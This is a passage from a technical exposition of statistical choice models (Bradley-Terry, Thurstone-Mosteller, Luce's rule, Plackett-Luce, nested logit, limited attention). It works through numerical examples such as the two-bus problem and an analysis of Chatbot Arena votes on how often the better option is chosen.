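A difference of one percentage point is very hard to detect, because estimating a probability near 73 percent to within one point, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 7,600 choices from the same menu. Consistent with this, Bradley found that the two models gave very similar results in applications, citing a 1958 comparison that used tests of typewriter carbon paper. He compared choosing between them to choosing between logistic and normal curves in biological assays, where researchers use both.

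The two curves have different shapes, so no rescaling makes them identical. Linacre's *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function* compares the gaps that the two standard curves assign to the same percentage. Near 50 percent, the logistic gap is about 1.6 times the normal one. The ratio rises to 1.65 at 80 percent, 1.80 at 96 percent, and above 2.2 at 99.9 percent.

The models therefore differ most on near-certain choices. Under Bradley-Terry, once the gap is large, each further unit of utility cuts the frequency of mistakes by a factor of about 2.7. Under the rescaled normal curve, the factor keeps growing, from 5.7 between gaps of 4 and 5 to 7.8 between gaps of 5 and 6. At a gap of 6, a Bradley-Terry user picks the worse option about once in 400 choices, and a Thurstone-Mosteller user about once in 4,700. The difference is tiny in percentage points, but it matters for judging how bad a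 rare mistake is.

It also matters for inference. If a user picks A over B 999 times in 1,000, the estimated gap is 6.9 under Bradley-Terry and 5.3 under the rescaled normal curve. With two mistakes instead of one, the estimates are 6.2 and 4.9. With no mistakes, both are infinite. Mosteller reports that researchers usually dealt with this by throwing out comparisons beyond a cutoff such as 2 standard deviations, where the better option wins about 98 percent of the time. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that the problem is unavoidable, because the worst-case error in estimating the utilities has no limit unless the observer can assume a limit on how far apart the options are.

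### The noise parameter

So far the amount of noise has been fixed. To let it vary, Shah and colleagues divide the utility gap by a noise parameter σ. Other researchers multiply by its inverse, β, which gives

p(i over j) = F(β(u(i) − u(j))).

In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026), for example, voters have Gumbel noise of scale 1/β, so their rankings follow their true utilities more closely when β is higher. This is why β is often called a "rationality" parameter.

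With a utility gap of 1, a Bradley-Terry user picks the better option 52.5 percent of the time if β is 0.1, 73.1 percent if it is 1, and 99.3 percent if it is 5. The user is reasonable for any positive, finite β, though their choices approach random as β approaches zero and approach always picking the better option as β grows without limit.

An observer cannot measure β from choices alone, because utility has no natural scale. A user with β = 2 and a utility gap of 1 between the options has the same choice probabilities as a user with β = 1 and a gap of 2. The first user chooses more carefully but cares less about the difference between the options. Thurstone avoided the problem by using the noise as his unit of measurement, so that a gap of 1 meant one standard deviation of the noise on a single option. Most people who use Bradley-Terry do the same implicitly by setting β to 1.

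Comparing a user's choices in two situations can separate β from the utility gap only with a further assumption. Suppose a user picks A over B 88 percent of the time when rested and 73 percent when tired. Under Bradley-Terry, β times the utility gap has fallen from 2 to 1. If the utilities are the same in both states, tiredness has halved β. But the user may choose just as carefully when tired and care only half as much about which option they get.

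These formulas also assume that β is positive, so that users choose better options more often. A user with β = −1 would choose the worse option more often, with the same probabilities as a user with β = 1 whose utilities were reversed.

### What the formulas add to direction

Bradley reproduces taste-test data that show how much more an observer can infer with a formula. Tasters made 372 paired comparisons among four versions of a product, but nobody compared version 3 with version 4. Version 2 beat each of the others at least 73 percent of the time. Version 3 beat version 1 in 72 percent of their comparisons, and version 4 beat version 1 in 60 percent.

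Taking these percentages at face value, an observer who assumes only order preservation can conclude that version 2 is the best and version 1 the worst, but cannot tell whether version 3 is better than version 4. Under Bradley-Terry, the best-fitting strengths for versions 1 to 4 are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, so version 3 should beat version 4 about 62 percent of the time. For the five pairs that the tasters did compare, the fitted percentages are all within five points of the observed ones. Bradley's test did not reject the model, though with so few pairs it could have detected only a fairly large failure.

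The prediction for versions 3 and 4 depends on three claims that go beyond direction.

Suppose a user picks A over B 70 percent of the time, and B over C 70 percent of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds multiply, so 7 to 3 and 7 to 3 make 49 to 9, and the user must pick A over C 84.5 percent of the time. Under Thurstone-Mosteller, the figure is 85.3 percent. If we assume only that the user is reasonable, they could pick A over C 51 percent of the time, or 99 percent. The two curves differ by less than a percentage point here, but using either one rules out almost everything that order preservation allows.

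Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen arguments that lead to the logistic curve in particular. One assumes that an option's total number of wins contains all the information in the data about its strength. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If all three results were reversed, each option would still have one win, so the two cycles should be equally likely. They are equally likely only if the odds multiply, as they do under Bradley-Terry. In the example, each cycle has a probability of 7.6 percent. Under Thurstone-Mosteller the probabilities are 7.2 and 7.7 percent, so knowing which option beat which adds a little information to the win totals. Arguments like this one explain why statisticians find the logistic curve convenient, but they are not evidence that people choose this way.

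Thurstone saw that the same curve might not apply to every pair of options. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, he explained that people notice two equal gaps equally often only if the noise is the same for all the options. For example, a handwriting sample that strikes the observer very differently from one day to the next is harder to tell apart from its neighbors.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the claim on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI models' answers. They suspected that voters would pick the better of two closely related models more often than Bradley-Terry predicts, because such models share most of their quirks. For instance, the larger version of Llama 3 should beat the smaller one 60.3 percent of the time, based on how both did against the same opponents, but it won 64.7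 percent of 7,797 direct votes, not counting ties.

Across all pairs of versions of the same model, the votes were as one-sided as Bradley-Terry would predict for a gap 37 percent larger. When Bakshi and colleagues included ties, the figure fell to 21 percent. A smaller set of newer votes gave 23 percent, but with a margin of error that included zero. It is also unclear from the data how much of the effect arises because the votes come from many people with different tastes. Correcting for the effect improved the predicted odds but hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, as one would expect if the steepness of the curve varies between pairs but its direction stays the same. A user whose choices fit this pattern would violate the Bradley-Terry formula but still be reasonable.

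**Dependence on differences only.** If only the difference in utility matters, a user chooses between options worth 102 and 101 exactly as between options worth 2 and 1. Differences also add up, so the gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If the user picks A over B 90 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent, they must therefore pick A over C at least as often as the larger of the two, 90 percent. This property is called *strong stochastic transitivity*, and it holds for every link function. A reasonable user can violate it. If A and C are as hard to compare as the very different laptops mentioned earlier, the user might pick A only 60 percent of the time.

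Together, the three claims mean that a few numbers determine many choice probabilities in Bradley-Terry. Ten options form 45 pairs, and all 45 probabilities follow from nine free numbers, the utilities of nine options relative to the tenth.

### Where Bradley-Terry stands today

This simplicity helps explain why Bradley-Terry is still so widely used. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* treats it as the base model for comparisons between two options, much as the bell curve is a base model elsewhere in statistics. The datasets it covers range from 5,300 games between 32 American football teams to 95 million records of students answering practice questions, where each answer counts as a contest between a student and a question. Developers of AI language models use the formula to learn from people's judgments between pairs of responses. They replace the list of utilities with a function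 that scores any response to any prompt, including responses nobody has compared.

The review's main criticism is that the model cannot represent cycles such as rock-paper-scissors, in which no option is best. Order preservation also rules out cycles, so assuming only order preservation would not help. The other restrictions are easier to loosen. In 2026, Song and colleagues studied a model that keeps the dependence on utility differences but estimates the link function from the data instead of fixing it in advance. The review lists as an open question whether more flexible models of this kind would represent people's preferences better in practice.

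## Choosing from larger sets and ranking them: Luce and Plackett-Luce

Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller cover only menus of two options. To predict what a user does when C is added to A and B, we need a rule that relates choice probabilities across menus of different sizes. In 1959 the American psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed one that doesn't involve utility or noise. It leads to the plain logit rule, which extends to a model of how people rank a whole list.

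### Luce's choice axiom

Suppose a user chooses lunch from a long menu T. The user could first narrow the menu down to the soups, S, and then choose a soup. Write p(S | T) for the probability that the user's choice from T is one of the options in S. *Luce's choice axiom* states that

p(i | T) = p(S | T) · p(i | S)

for every menu T, every smaller menu S inside it, and every option i in S. In other words, choosing the tomato soup directly has the same probability as settling on soup and then choosing tomato. Luce did not think this would hold everywhere. As Hamilton and colleagues report, he expected the outcome of a complex decision to depend on how the person groups the options along the way, and he defended the axiom for simple decisions only.

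Luce added the assumption that in a menu of two, neither option has probability zero. A formula for every menu then follows:

1. Let T contain all the options, and define the strength of option i as v(i) = p(i | T).
2. Rearranging the axiom gives p(i | S) = p(i | T) / p(S | T).
3. The probability of choosing something in S is the sum of the probabilities of its members, so p(S | T) is the sum of v(j) over all options j in S.

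Therefore

p(i | S) = v(i) / (the sum of v(j) over all options j in S).

This is *Luce's rule*. Only the ratios of the strengths matter, so multiplying every strength by the same positive number doesn't change the choice probabilities. For a menu of two, the rule is the Bradley-Terry formula.

The axiom cuts the number of free parameters in a choice rule from five to two with three options, and from 4,097 to nine with ten options. For the user who picks A on 60 days, B on 30 and C on 10, Luce's rule gives the options strengths of 6, 3 and 1. This user must then pick A over B 67 percent of the time, B over C 75 percent, and A over C 86 percent. If we know only that the user is reasonable, each of these figures could be anything between 50 and 100 percent.

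### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Dividing the formula for i by the formula for j gives

p(i | S) / p(j | S) = v(i) / v(j),

which does not depend on S. The ratio of two options' probabilities is thus the same in every menu that contains both. This property is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

The constant-ratio property is equivalent to the axiom. If the ratios between the probabilities of options in S are the same as they were in T, then each option's probability in S is its probability in T times a common factor. The probabilities in S must add up to 1, so the factor is 1 / p(S | T), which gives the axiom.

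The name comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow. In his version, which is about choices without randomness, adding options the user would not choose leaves the choice unchanged. Luce called his own axiom a "canon of probabilistic rationality" and considered it the natural counterpart of Arrow's. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) relates the two by dropping the assumption that probabilities are positive. It proves that a user satisfies the choice axiom exactly when the user first discards all but the best options, according to a fixed ranking that may contain ties, and then uses Luce's rule to choose among those that remain. The perfect maximizer therefore satisfies the axiom. So does a maximizer who picks one of two equally good soups 80% of the time, although a reasonable user would have to choose them equally often.

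Checking the axiom on real data takes some care because the classical results assume that an observer has seen choices from every menu, or from every pair, and actual datasets usually contain neither. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) points out this problem and works out what the rule implies for an arbitrary collection of menus.

### From strengths to true utility

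A user can satisfy Luce's axiom without being reasonable, because Luce's strengths summarize how often the user chooses each option, and the axiom doesn't tie them to how good the options are. For example, the default-weighted user follows Luce's rule, with strengths of 0.74, 2.17 and 0.1, yet favors B over A, the better option.

The usual way to make the connection is to assume that v(i) = e^u(i), as with Bradley-Terry. In the running example, A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, so their strengths are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. The probabilities are

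- A: 7.389 / 11.107 = 0.665
- B: 2.718 / 11.107 = 0.245
- C: 1 / 11.107 = 0.090

With this assumption, Luce's rule is the plain logit rule, and both of the conditions defined earlier hold.

**Order preservation.** Within a menu, all the choice probabilities have the same denominator, and the numerator e^u(i) increases with utility. Better options therefore have higher probabilities, and equally good options have equal ones.

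**Responsiveness.** If R is the total strength of i's rivals, then p(i | S) = v(i) / (v(i) + R) = 1 − R / (v(i) + R). When u(i) rises and the rivals stay the same, v(i) rises, so R / (v(i) + R) shrinks and p(i | S) rises.

Neither argument depends on the exponential function. Any strictly increasing function that turns utilities into positive strengths would do.

Under Luce's rule, an improved option also takes share from every rival in proportion to what that rival had. If C's utility rises from 0 to 1, its probability rises from 9.0 to 21.2 percent. A falls from 66.5 to 57.6 percent and B from 24.5 to 21.2, so each loses 13 percent of its earlier share. This is hard to believe when the improved option closely resembles one of its rivals, such as a blue bus competing with a red bus and a car.

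### Ranking by repeated choice

A ranking contains more information than a single choice. Three options have six possible rankings, and ten have more than 3.6 million. In *The Analysis of Permutations*, Plackett (1975) defined probabilities for the rankings of r objects using up to r! − 1 free parameters, enough to fit any set of ranking probabilities. The model now called Plackett-Luce needs only r − 1. Plackett applied his probabilities to election votes, among other data.

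In the *Plackett-Luce* model, the user picks a favorite from the full menu by Luce's rule, removes it, picks a favorite from what is left, and continues until nothing remains. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is

v(A) / (v(A) + v(B) + v(C)) × v(B) / (v(B) + v(C)).

With the strengths above, this is 0.665 × 0.731, or about 0.486, so the user ranks all three options correctly a little less than half the time.

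*Leading the Field* (Evans, Rivest and Stark, 2018) describes a physical picture of the same model. A vase holds balls of a different color for each option, and the number of balls of each color is proportional to that option's strength. If we draw the balls one at a time without putting them back, and write down each color when it first appears, the order of the colors is a Plackett-Luce ranking.

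A ranks above B if the first ball drawn from the vase that belongs to either of them belongs to A. The odds of this are v(A) to v(B), whatever else is in the vase. Pairwise orders within a Plackett-Luce ranking therefore follow the Bradley-Terry formula, however many options there are. With three options, for example, A ranks above B if the user picks A first, or picks C first and then A. The total probability is 0.665 + 0.090 × 0.731 = 0.731, the same as when the user chooses between A and B alone.

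The true order is also always the most likely ranking. If two neighbors in a ranking are in the wrong order, swapping them makes the whole ranking more probable. The two numerators stay the same, but the stronger option leaves the menu one step earlier, so the denominator for the next choice is smaller. Repeating such swaps eventually leads to the true order.

Users can also rank from the bottom, by picking the worst option first. The natural version of the model gives each option a strength of 1 / v(i) for being picked as the worst. Pairwise choices are the same in both directions, but the rankings are not:

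| Ranking, best to worst | Picking the best first (%) | Picking the worst first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| B, A, C | 21.6 | 17.9 |
| A, C, B | 17.9 | 21.6 |
| C, A, B | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| B, C, A | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| C, B, A | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The discrepancy puzzled choice theorists for years, because they saw no obvious reason for the direction of ranking to matter. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, explained it by the shape of the noise. Gumbel noise has a longer tail on the right, and ranking from the bottom in effect moves that tail to the left. The asymmetry is mild, so the discrepancy is small. In a computer search with three options, Yellott found no discrepancy above five percentage points, and a difference that small would be very hard to detect in an experiment.

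We can connect Plackett-Luce to Gumbel noise by imagining a race between the options. Option i's finishing time is random and follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 / v(i), so stronger options tend to finish sooner. *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (2023) proves that the finishing order is a Plackett-Luce ranking. Exponential times are memoryless, so once A has finished, the probability that B beats C is the same as it was at the start. The negative logarithm of option i's time is u(i) plus Gumbel noise, so ordering the options from first to last finisher is the same as ordering them from highest to lowest total in a random utility model.

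Under Luce's rule, therefore, a user who forms one noisy impression of each option and sorts the options accordingly produces the same rankings as a user who makes a series of fresh choices. Yellott shows that, for three options, the two procedures agree in a random utility model only if the choices satisfy Luce's axiom.

### Identical noise of any shape

Thurstone's model also extends to larger menus, with independent noise from the same distribution for every option. Thurstone assumed normal noise, but suppose we require only that the noise has *full support*, meaning that its density is above zero everywhere, so it can take any value.

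A user with this kind of noise is always reasonable. As we saw earlier, a random utility model with independent, identically distributed noise is label-free, so it preserves order if it is also responsive. It is responsive because, if the true utility of option i rises by d, the user still chooses i whenever they did before, and now also chooses it when its noisy utility was less than d below that of the best alternative. The noise can take any value, so this happens with positive probability, and the user becomes more likely to choose i.

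If the noise lacks full support, the better option might only be at least as likely to be chosen as the worse one, not strictly more likely. Evans and colleagues prove this weaker result for independent, identically distributed noise, and show with an example that such noise alone doesn't guarantee strict order preservation. If the noise is uniform between 0 and 1 and the utilities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, A's total is always above 2 and B's is always below it. The user therefore always chooses A, and B and C both have probability zero even though B has higher utility.

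Most of these users violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the next table shows for the running example. The table includes reversed Gumbel noise, which gives the same choice probabilities as ordinary Gumbel noise when there are only two options. The normal noise has a variance of 1.

| Noise | Percentages for A, B and C | Odds of B over C without A | Odds of B over C with A |
|---|---|---|---|
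| Gumbel (Luce's rule) | 66.5, 24.5, 9.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Reversed Gumbel | 70.2, 24.5, 5.3 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Normal | 72.9, 22.4, 4.7 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

All three users favor A over B and B over C in every menu. But with normal or reversed Gumbel noise, the odds of choosing B over C are much higher when A is on the menu, even though B and C haven't changed.

The reason is that A is usually hard to beat, so B and C win only when their totals are unusually high. Suppose the higher of B's and C's totals is 1. With normal noise, the odds that it belongs to B are 2.8 to 1. If the higher total is 3, the odds are 12 to 1, because C would need a noise term of 3, which is far rarer than the 2 that B needs. With Gumbel noise, as the derivation of Bradley-Terry showed, the odds are 2.7 to 1 whatever the higher total is, so A's presence doesn't change the odds between B and C.

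### Yellott's theorem

Is there any other noise for which A's presence makes no difference? By 1965, Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley had shown that Gumbel noise leads to Luce's rule, but nobody knew whether it was the only kind. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that it is. The theorem applies under these conditions:

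1. The user takes the option with the highest total of utility plus noise.
2. The noise terms of different options are independent and have the same distribution.
3. The difference between two noise terms has a distribution function that is continuous and strictly increasing over the whole number line. The probability of choosing one option over another therefore changes smoothly with the utility gap and never reaches 0 or 1.
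4. The observer knows the choice probabilities for a menu of three and for each of the three pairs inside it.

Under these conditions, the choice probabilities that the model can produce, as the utilities range over all possible values, are exactly those that satisfy Luce's axiom if and only if the probability that the noise is at most x is

exp(−e^−(ax + b))

for some positive number a and some number b. This is Gumbel noise with any spread and any average. Changing a only changes the unit of utility, and changing b moves every option's total by the same amount.

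The theorem is about the model as a whole, so a single set of utilities isn't enough to determine whether the noise is Gumbel. If A, B and C are equally good, for example, each gets one third of the choices from the full menu and half from any pair that includes it. This agrees with Luce's rule whatever the shape of the noise.

The menu of three is essential, because Gumbel noise is not the only kind that gives Bradley-Terry choices between two options. Reversed Gumbel noise does too, as does a more complicated example from 1964 that Yellott cites. With three options, the user picks A when B's noise minus A's is less than A's utility minus B's, and the same is true with C in place of B. The probabilities of picking A at different utilities therefore give the joint distribution of the two noise differences. This is enough to recover the shape of the noise if the characteristic function, a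 transform of the noise distribution, is never zero. Gumbel noise meets this condition.

This proviso rules out a more general theorem. Yellott (1978), in *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models*, found infinitely many pairs of differently shaped noise distributions that give the same choice probabilities in every experiment with three options. Their densities are bumpy curves that would be implausible models of human judgment. Normal noise, by contrast, can be identified from choices between two options alone.

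The second condition matters too. Suppose a user with Gumbel noise also has good and bad days that raise or lower every option's total equally. The choices don't change, so they still follow Luce's rule, but the noise terms are now correlated and need not be Gumbel.

Yellott also gave a reason why someone might want Gumbel noise. If one tray holds a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and another holds ten identical servings of each, it seems natural that a person who takes one drink should be just as likely to take coffee from either tray. This requirement follows from Luce's axiom but is weaker than it. Yellott proved that, among noise models of this kind, only those with Gumbel noise meet the requirement for every number of servings.

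With normal noise, adding equal numbers of servings of each drink makes the user more likely to choose the better one. If coffee is better than tea by 1 and there is no milk, a user whose noise has variance 1 takes coffee 76 percent of the time when there is one cup of each, and 89 percent when there are ten of each. The best of ten impressions varies less than a single impression, so the user makes fewer mistakes.

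However, this calculation gives each cup its own independent noise. Someone who doesn't feel like coffee today is unlikely to choose it just because more cups are on offer. If all the cups of coffee share the same noise, extra cups make no difference under any noise distribution, and the argument for Gumbel noise no longer holds.

### Reasonable users who break Luce's rule

A user can be reasonable without following any of these noise models. In 1969 the zoologist Richard Dawkins proposed a model in which better options have lower thresholds. On each occasion, the user has a random level of excitement and picks at random among the options whose thresholds are below that level. If there are none, the user waits for another level.

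Suppose that when A, B and C are all available, excitement exceeds only A's threshold in 40 percent of choices, A's and B's in another 30 percent, and all three in the remaining 30 percent. The user then takes A 65 percent of the time, B 25 percent and C 10 percent. Between two options, the user takes A over B 70 percent of the time, B over C 75 percent, and A over C 85 percent. The better option is always more likely, so the user is reasonable. But the odds of B over C fall from 3 to 1 without A to 2.5 to 1 with it, so A's presence hurts B against C, whereas under normal noise it helped B.

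Yellott notes that the threshold model, Luce's model and Thurstone's model fit Dawkins's data on choices between two options about equally well. With three options, the threshold model gives C a 10 percent share whether B is nearly as good as A or barely better than C, whereas in a noise model that meets Yellott's conditions, C's share must fall whenever B improves. Yellott thought the threshold model's prediction was too strong to be true in general, but it is consistent with order preservation.

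Independence of irrelevant alternatives is therefore an assumption beyond reasonableness, and an observer who assumes it when it doesn't hold will get the probabilities wrong. Someone who sees the normal-noise user choose from the full menu and applies Luce's rule will predict that the user picks B over C 83 percent of the time when A is missing, but the true figure is 76 percent. The observer would still be right that B is better than C, because that conclusion requires only that the user is reasonable.

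## Models in which the better option can be chosen less often

In the order-preserving noise models covered so far, the options differ only in utility. In many other respectable models, some options may also be noisier than others, closely resemble each other or be easy to overlook, so a worse option can be chosen more often than a better one. This can also happen when every user is reasonable, if an observer pools the choices of users who want different things.

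### Unequal noise

Suppose a user is choosing between an old favorite restaurant and some new ones. The old favorite has a utility of 0.2, and the user's impression of it never varies. Each new restaurant has a utility of 0, but the user's impression of it includes independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.

With one new restaurant, the user chooses the old favorite whenever the noise is below 0.2, which happens 57.9 percent of the time. With three, the noise must be below 0.2 for all of them, which happens with probability 0.579³, or 19.4 percent.

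| New restaurants on the menu | Old favorite (%) | Each new restaurant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 33.6 | 33.2 |
| 3 | 19.4 | 26.9 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 10.0 |

With three or more rivals, the best restaurant is chosen least often. The winner from a long menu has usually made an unusually good impression, which the old favorite never does. To be chosen more often than each of three rivals, the favorite would need a utility above 0.33; with ten rivals, it would need about 0.80. The noise is independent and the user always chooses the highest total, but the noise is not identically distributed across restaurants.

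Evans and colleagues proved a general version of this for options that are equally good. If the noise is normal and independent but has a different spread for each option, then in any menu of three or more, the noisier an option is, the more likely the user is to pick it. From a menu of only two, the user is equally likely to pick either. With three options whose standard deviations are 2, 1 and 1, the probabilities are 39.8, 30.1 and 30.1 percent. The noisiest option is also the most likely to come last. The same mathematics helps explain why the schools with the highest average test scores are often small, since an average over few students varies more.

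Unequal noise can even make the worst option the one chosen most often. Goeree and colleagues consider options worth 1, 2 and 3, with noise variances of 100, 10 and 0.01 respectively. The user picks them about 39, 25 and 36 percent of the time (the paper gives rounded figures of 50, 25 and 25). Goeree and colleagues wrote that they knew of no systematic evidence of people behaving this way, and a variance ratio of 10,000 to 1 is extreme. The restaurant example, however, requires only one option that the user knows well and a few that they don't.

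In menus of two, unequal normal noise does no such damage. Thurstone's formula still holds, with a separate variance for each option:

p(i over j) = Φ((u(i) − u(j)) / √(σ(i)² + σ(j)²)),

where σ(i) is the standard deviation of option i's noise. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) uses this form for preferences between AI responses. Whatever the variances are, the better option wins more than half the time.

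But each pair now has its own scale, and this breaks strong stochastic transitivity. Let A, B and C be worth 2, 1 and 0 as usual, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 for A and B and 3 for C. The user picks

- A over B 92 percent of the time,
- B over C 63 percent of the time,
- A over C 74 percent of the time.

Strong stochastic transitivity would require the last figure to be at least 92 percent. The user is still reasonable on every menu of two, but not on the full menu, where they choose A with probability 69 percent, B with 6 percent and C with 25 percent. B can win only when the user's impression of A is poor, which is rare because their impressions of A and B vary little, whereas their impression of C is sometimes good enough to beat both. An observer would rank the three options correctly from the pairwise choices alone, but would wrongly place C above B if they saw only choices from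 the full menu.

### Correlated noise and the two buses

In a 1960 review of Luce's book, Debreu objected that the choice axiom gives the wrong answer when two options are nearly the same. His example used two recordings of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony by the same orchestra under different conductors. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, point out that preferences between conductors can be strong, and prefer McFadden's later version with buses. Suppose a commuter can drive or take a blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. As *Debreu's choice model* summarizes the objection, the red bus should halve the blue bus's probability and leave the car's unchanged, which Luce's rule doesn't allow. In the version Bierlaire uses for teaching in *Nested logit models*, the car and the bus take equally long and each has a probability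 of one half. When the second bus is added, plain logit gives each of the three options a probability of one third.

Now suppose the buses are slightly better than the car, so that each bus has a utility of 0.1 and the car has a utility of 0. The car and the blue bus have independent Gumbel noise, and the red bus has the same noise as the blue bus, because whatever makes the commuter like one bus today applies to the other. When only one bus is available, the commuter takes it 52.5 percent of the time and drives 47.5 percent. Adding the second bus doesn't change how often the commuter drives, because it is preferred to the car on the same mornings as the first. The two buses split the 52.5 percent, at about 26 percent each. The commuter therefore takes each bus little more than half as often as the car, even though each bus is better.

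The better option can be chosen less often here because the noise is not independent across options. Equal correlation between every pair of options would not cause this, as we saw earlier, but the buses' noise terms are correlated with each other and not with the car's.

Debreu's objection to Luce's axiom also applies to order preservation. A reasonable commuter has to take each bus more often than the car, whatever the formula, so the car's probability must be below one third. Plain logit gives 31.1 percent for the car and 34.4 percent for each bus. The order-preserving prediction is implausible here because it implies that painting some of the buses a different color would persuade about a third of drivers to leave their cars at home.

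Listing "bus" as a single option removes the problem, because the commuter then chooses the better option more often than the worse one. Whether a user counts as reasonable can therefore depend on how finely the observer divides the menu.

**Nested logit.** One standard remedy groups similar options into *nests*, here one nest for the buses and another for the car. *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* gives the formula, which amounts to a choice in two stages. Each nest has a parameter λ between 0 and 1, and its strength is

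(the sum of e^(u(j)/λ) over all options j in the nest)^λ.

The user picks a nest with probability proportional to its strength, then picks option i within it with probability proportional to e^(u(i)/λ). The quantity 1 − λ measures how correlated the noise is within the nest. If λ is 1 in every nest, the model is plain logit.

When each of the two buses has a utility of 0.1, the bus nest has a strength of 2^λ × e^0.1, and the car has a strength of 1. At a λ of 0.5, the car gets 39.0 percent and each bus gets 30.5 percent. As λ approaches 0, these shares approach 47.5 and 26 percent, as in the perfectly correlated case. Each bus is chosen more often than the car only if λ is above 0.86, so even mild correlation between the buses reverses the order. If each bus's utility exceeds the car's by more than the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, each bus is chosen more often at every λ.

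Nested logit therefore breaks order preservation only between nests. Within a nest, the better of two options always has the higher probability, and the ratio of their probabilities doesn't depend on which other options are available.

**Correlated probit.** The other remedy keeps Thurstone's normal noise and estimates how it is correlated across options. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, proposed a practical way to do this because they found the independence of irrelevant alternatives unrealistic in many situations. If the noise on each option has a variance of 1 and the correlation between the two buses' noise is 0.8, the car gets 40 percent and each bus 30 percent. The car becomes more likely to be chosen than either bus once the correlation exceeds about 0.29.

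Both remedies treat the shared part of the commuter's impression as noise. In his textbook chapter *GEV* (2012), Train explains that the correlation comes from causes the researcher has failed to include. If the measured part of utility included all of them, only unrelated noise would remain, and plain logit could be correct. Suppose the commuter dislikes both buses on hot days. A researcher who records the temperature can give the buses a lower utility on those days, and the commuter may then be reasonable on hot days and on cool days taken separately. But if the shared part is a passing error of judgment, moving it into utility would be a mistake.

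### Limited attention

A user who ranks the options perfectly can still choose a worse one more often by failing to notice a better one. In Manzini and Mariotti's model, the user notices each option i with a fixed probability γ(i), independently of the others, and takes the best option among those noticed. A user who notices nothing leaves without choosing. Option i's probability is therefore

p(i | S) = γ(i) × (the product of 1 − γ(j) over all options j in S that are better than i).

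Suppose a shopper is choosing between A and C and prefers A. They notice A 40 percent of the time and, independently, notice C 90 percent of the time because it is heavily advertised. They take A whenever they notice it. They take C when they notice it but miss A, which happens 54 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.6). So they choose C more often than A, even though they never take C when they notice both.

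When B joins them, A still gets 40 percent. B gets 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent, and C falls to 27 percent because B takes half of C's former sales. The choices are now in the right order in the full menu but not in the pair, which is the reverse of what happened with unequal normal noise.

Some attention patterns fit no set of utilities at all. Manzini and Mariotti give an example with attention probabilities of 4/9 for A, 1/2 for B and 9/10 for C:

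| Menu | Better option (%) | Worse option (%) | No choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A: 44 | B: 28 | 28 |
| B and C | B: 50 | C: 45 | 5 |
| A and C | A: 44 | C: 50 | 6 |

The shopper chooses A more often than B, B more often than C, and C more often than A. Their ranking is consistent, but no utilities would make these choices reasonable. The cycle would remain if the shopper looked again whenever they noticed nothing, instead of leaving empty-handed, because this would multiply all the choice probabilities within a menu by the same factor.

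In these examples, the shopper doesn't notice every option equally often. If the shopper did, or noticed better options more often, better options would be chosen more often than worse ones. The shopper would notice a worse option no more often than a better one, and would choose it only when they missed the better one.

An observer who accepts the model can also recover the true ranking from how shares change when an option is removed. In the example with the advertised product, taking C off the full menu leaves A's share at 40 percent, but taking A off raises C's share from 27 to 45 percent. In the model, an option can take sales only from worse ones, so A must be better than C.

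The same choices could also come from a user who sees every option but is only sometimes in the mood for each. Manzini and Mariotti point out that choice data cannot distinguish the two interpretations, but a diner's reaction to a waiter's mistake might. If the waiter brings a better dish than the one ordered, a diner who had overlooked it on the menu will be pleased, while one who wasn't in the mood for it won't be. Ordering the worse dish was an error for the first diner but the right choice that evening for the second.

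Manzini and Mariotti also use the model to question Debreu's conclusion about the buses. Suppose a traveler prefers any bus to the train and notices each vehicle half the time. With one bus, the traveler takes the bus 50 percent of the time and the train 25 percent. Adding a second bus gives the traveler another chance to notice a bus, so the train's share falls to 12.5 percent and each bus gets 37.5 percent. The odds of choosing the blue bus over the train rise from 2 to 1 to 3 to 1, whereas Debreu expected them to fall. The right answer depends on why people's choices vary, which can't be determined from the similarity of the buses.

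The model's main simplification is that an option gets the same attention in every menu. Manzini and Mariotti cite a study of shoppers' brand choices in which awareness of one brand was roughly independent of awareness of another. The rationally inattentive user described earlier instead decides what to look at, and *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets* shows that such a user will typically ignore many options altogether.

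### Noise that depends only on rank

Manzini and Mariotti's model uses only the ranking of the options and ignores the size of the utility gaps between them. This doesn't explain why it breaks order preservation, because the *Mallows model* of rankings also ignores utility gaps and still preserves order.

*Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024) describes a model in which the user starts from the true ranking and flips each pair of options with the same probability p, less than one half. If the result is not a ranking, for instance because it puts A over B, B over C and C over A, the user starts again.

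Let p be one quarter, so that each flip makes a ranking one third as likely. A can come first without any flips, B only if the user flips it with A, and C only if the user flips it with both A and B. Their probabilities of coming first are therefore in the ratio 9 to 3 to 1, or about 69, 23 and 8 percent. In a longer list, each step down the true ranking also divides the probability by three.

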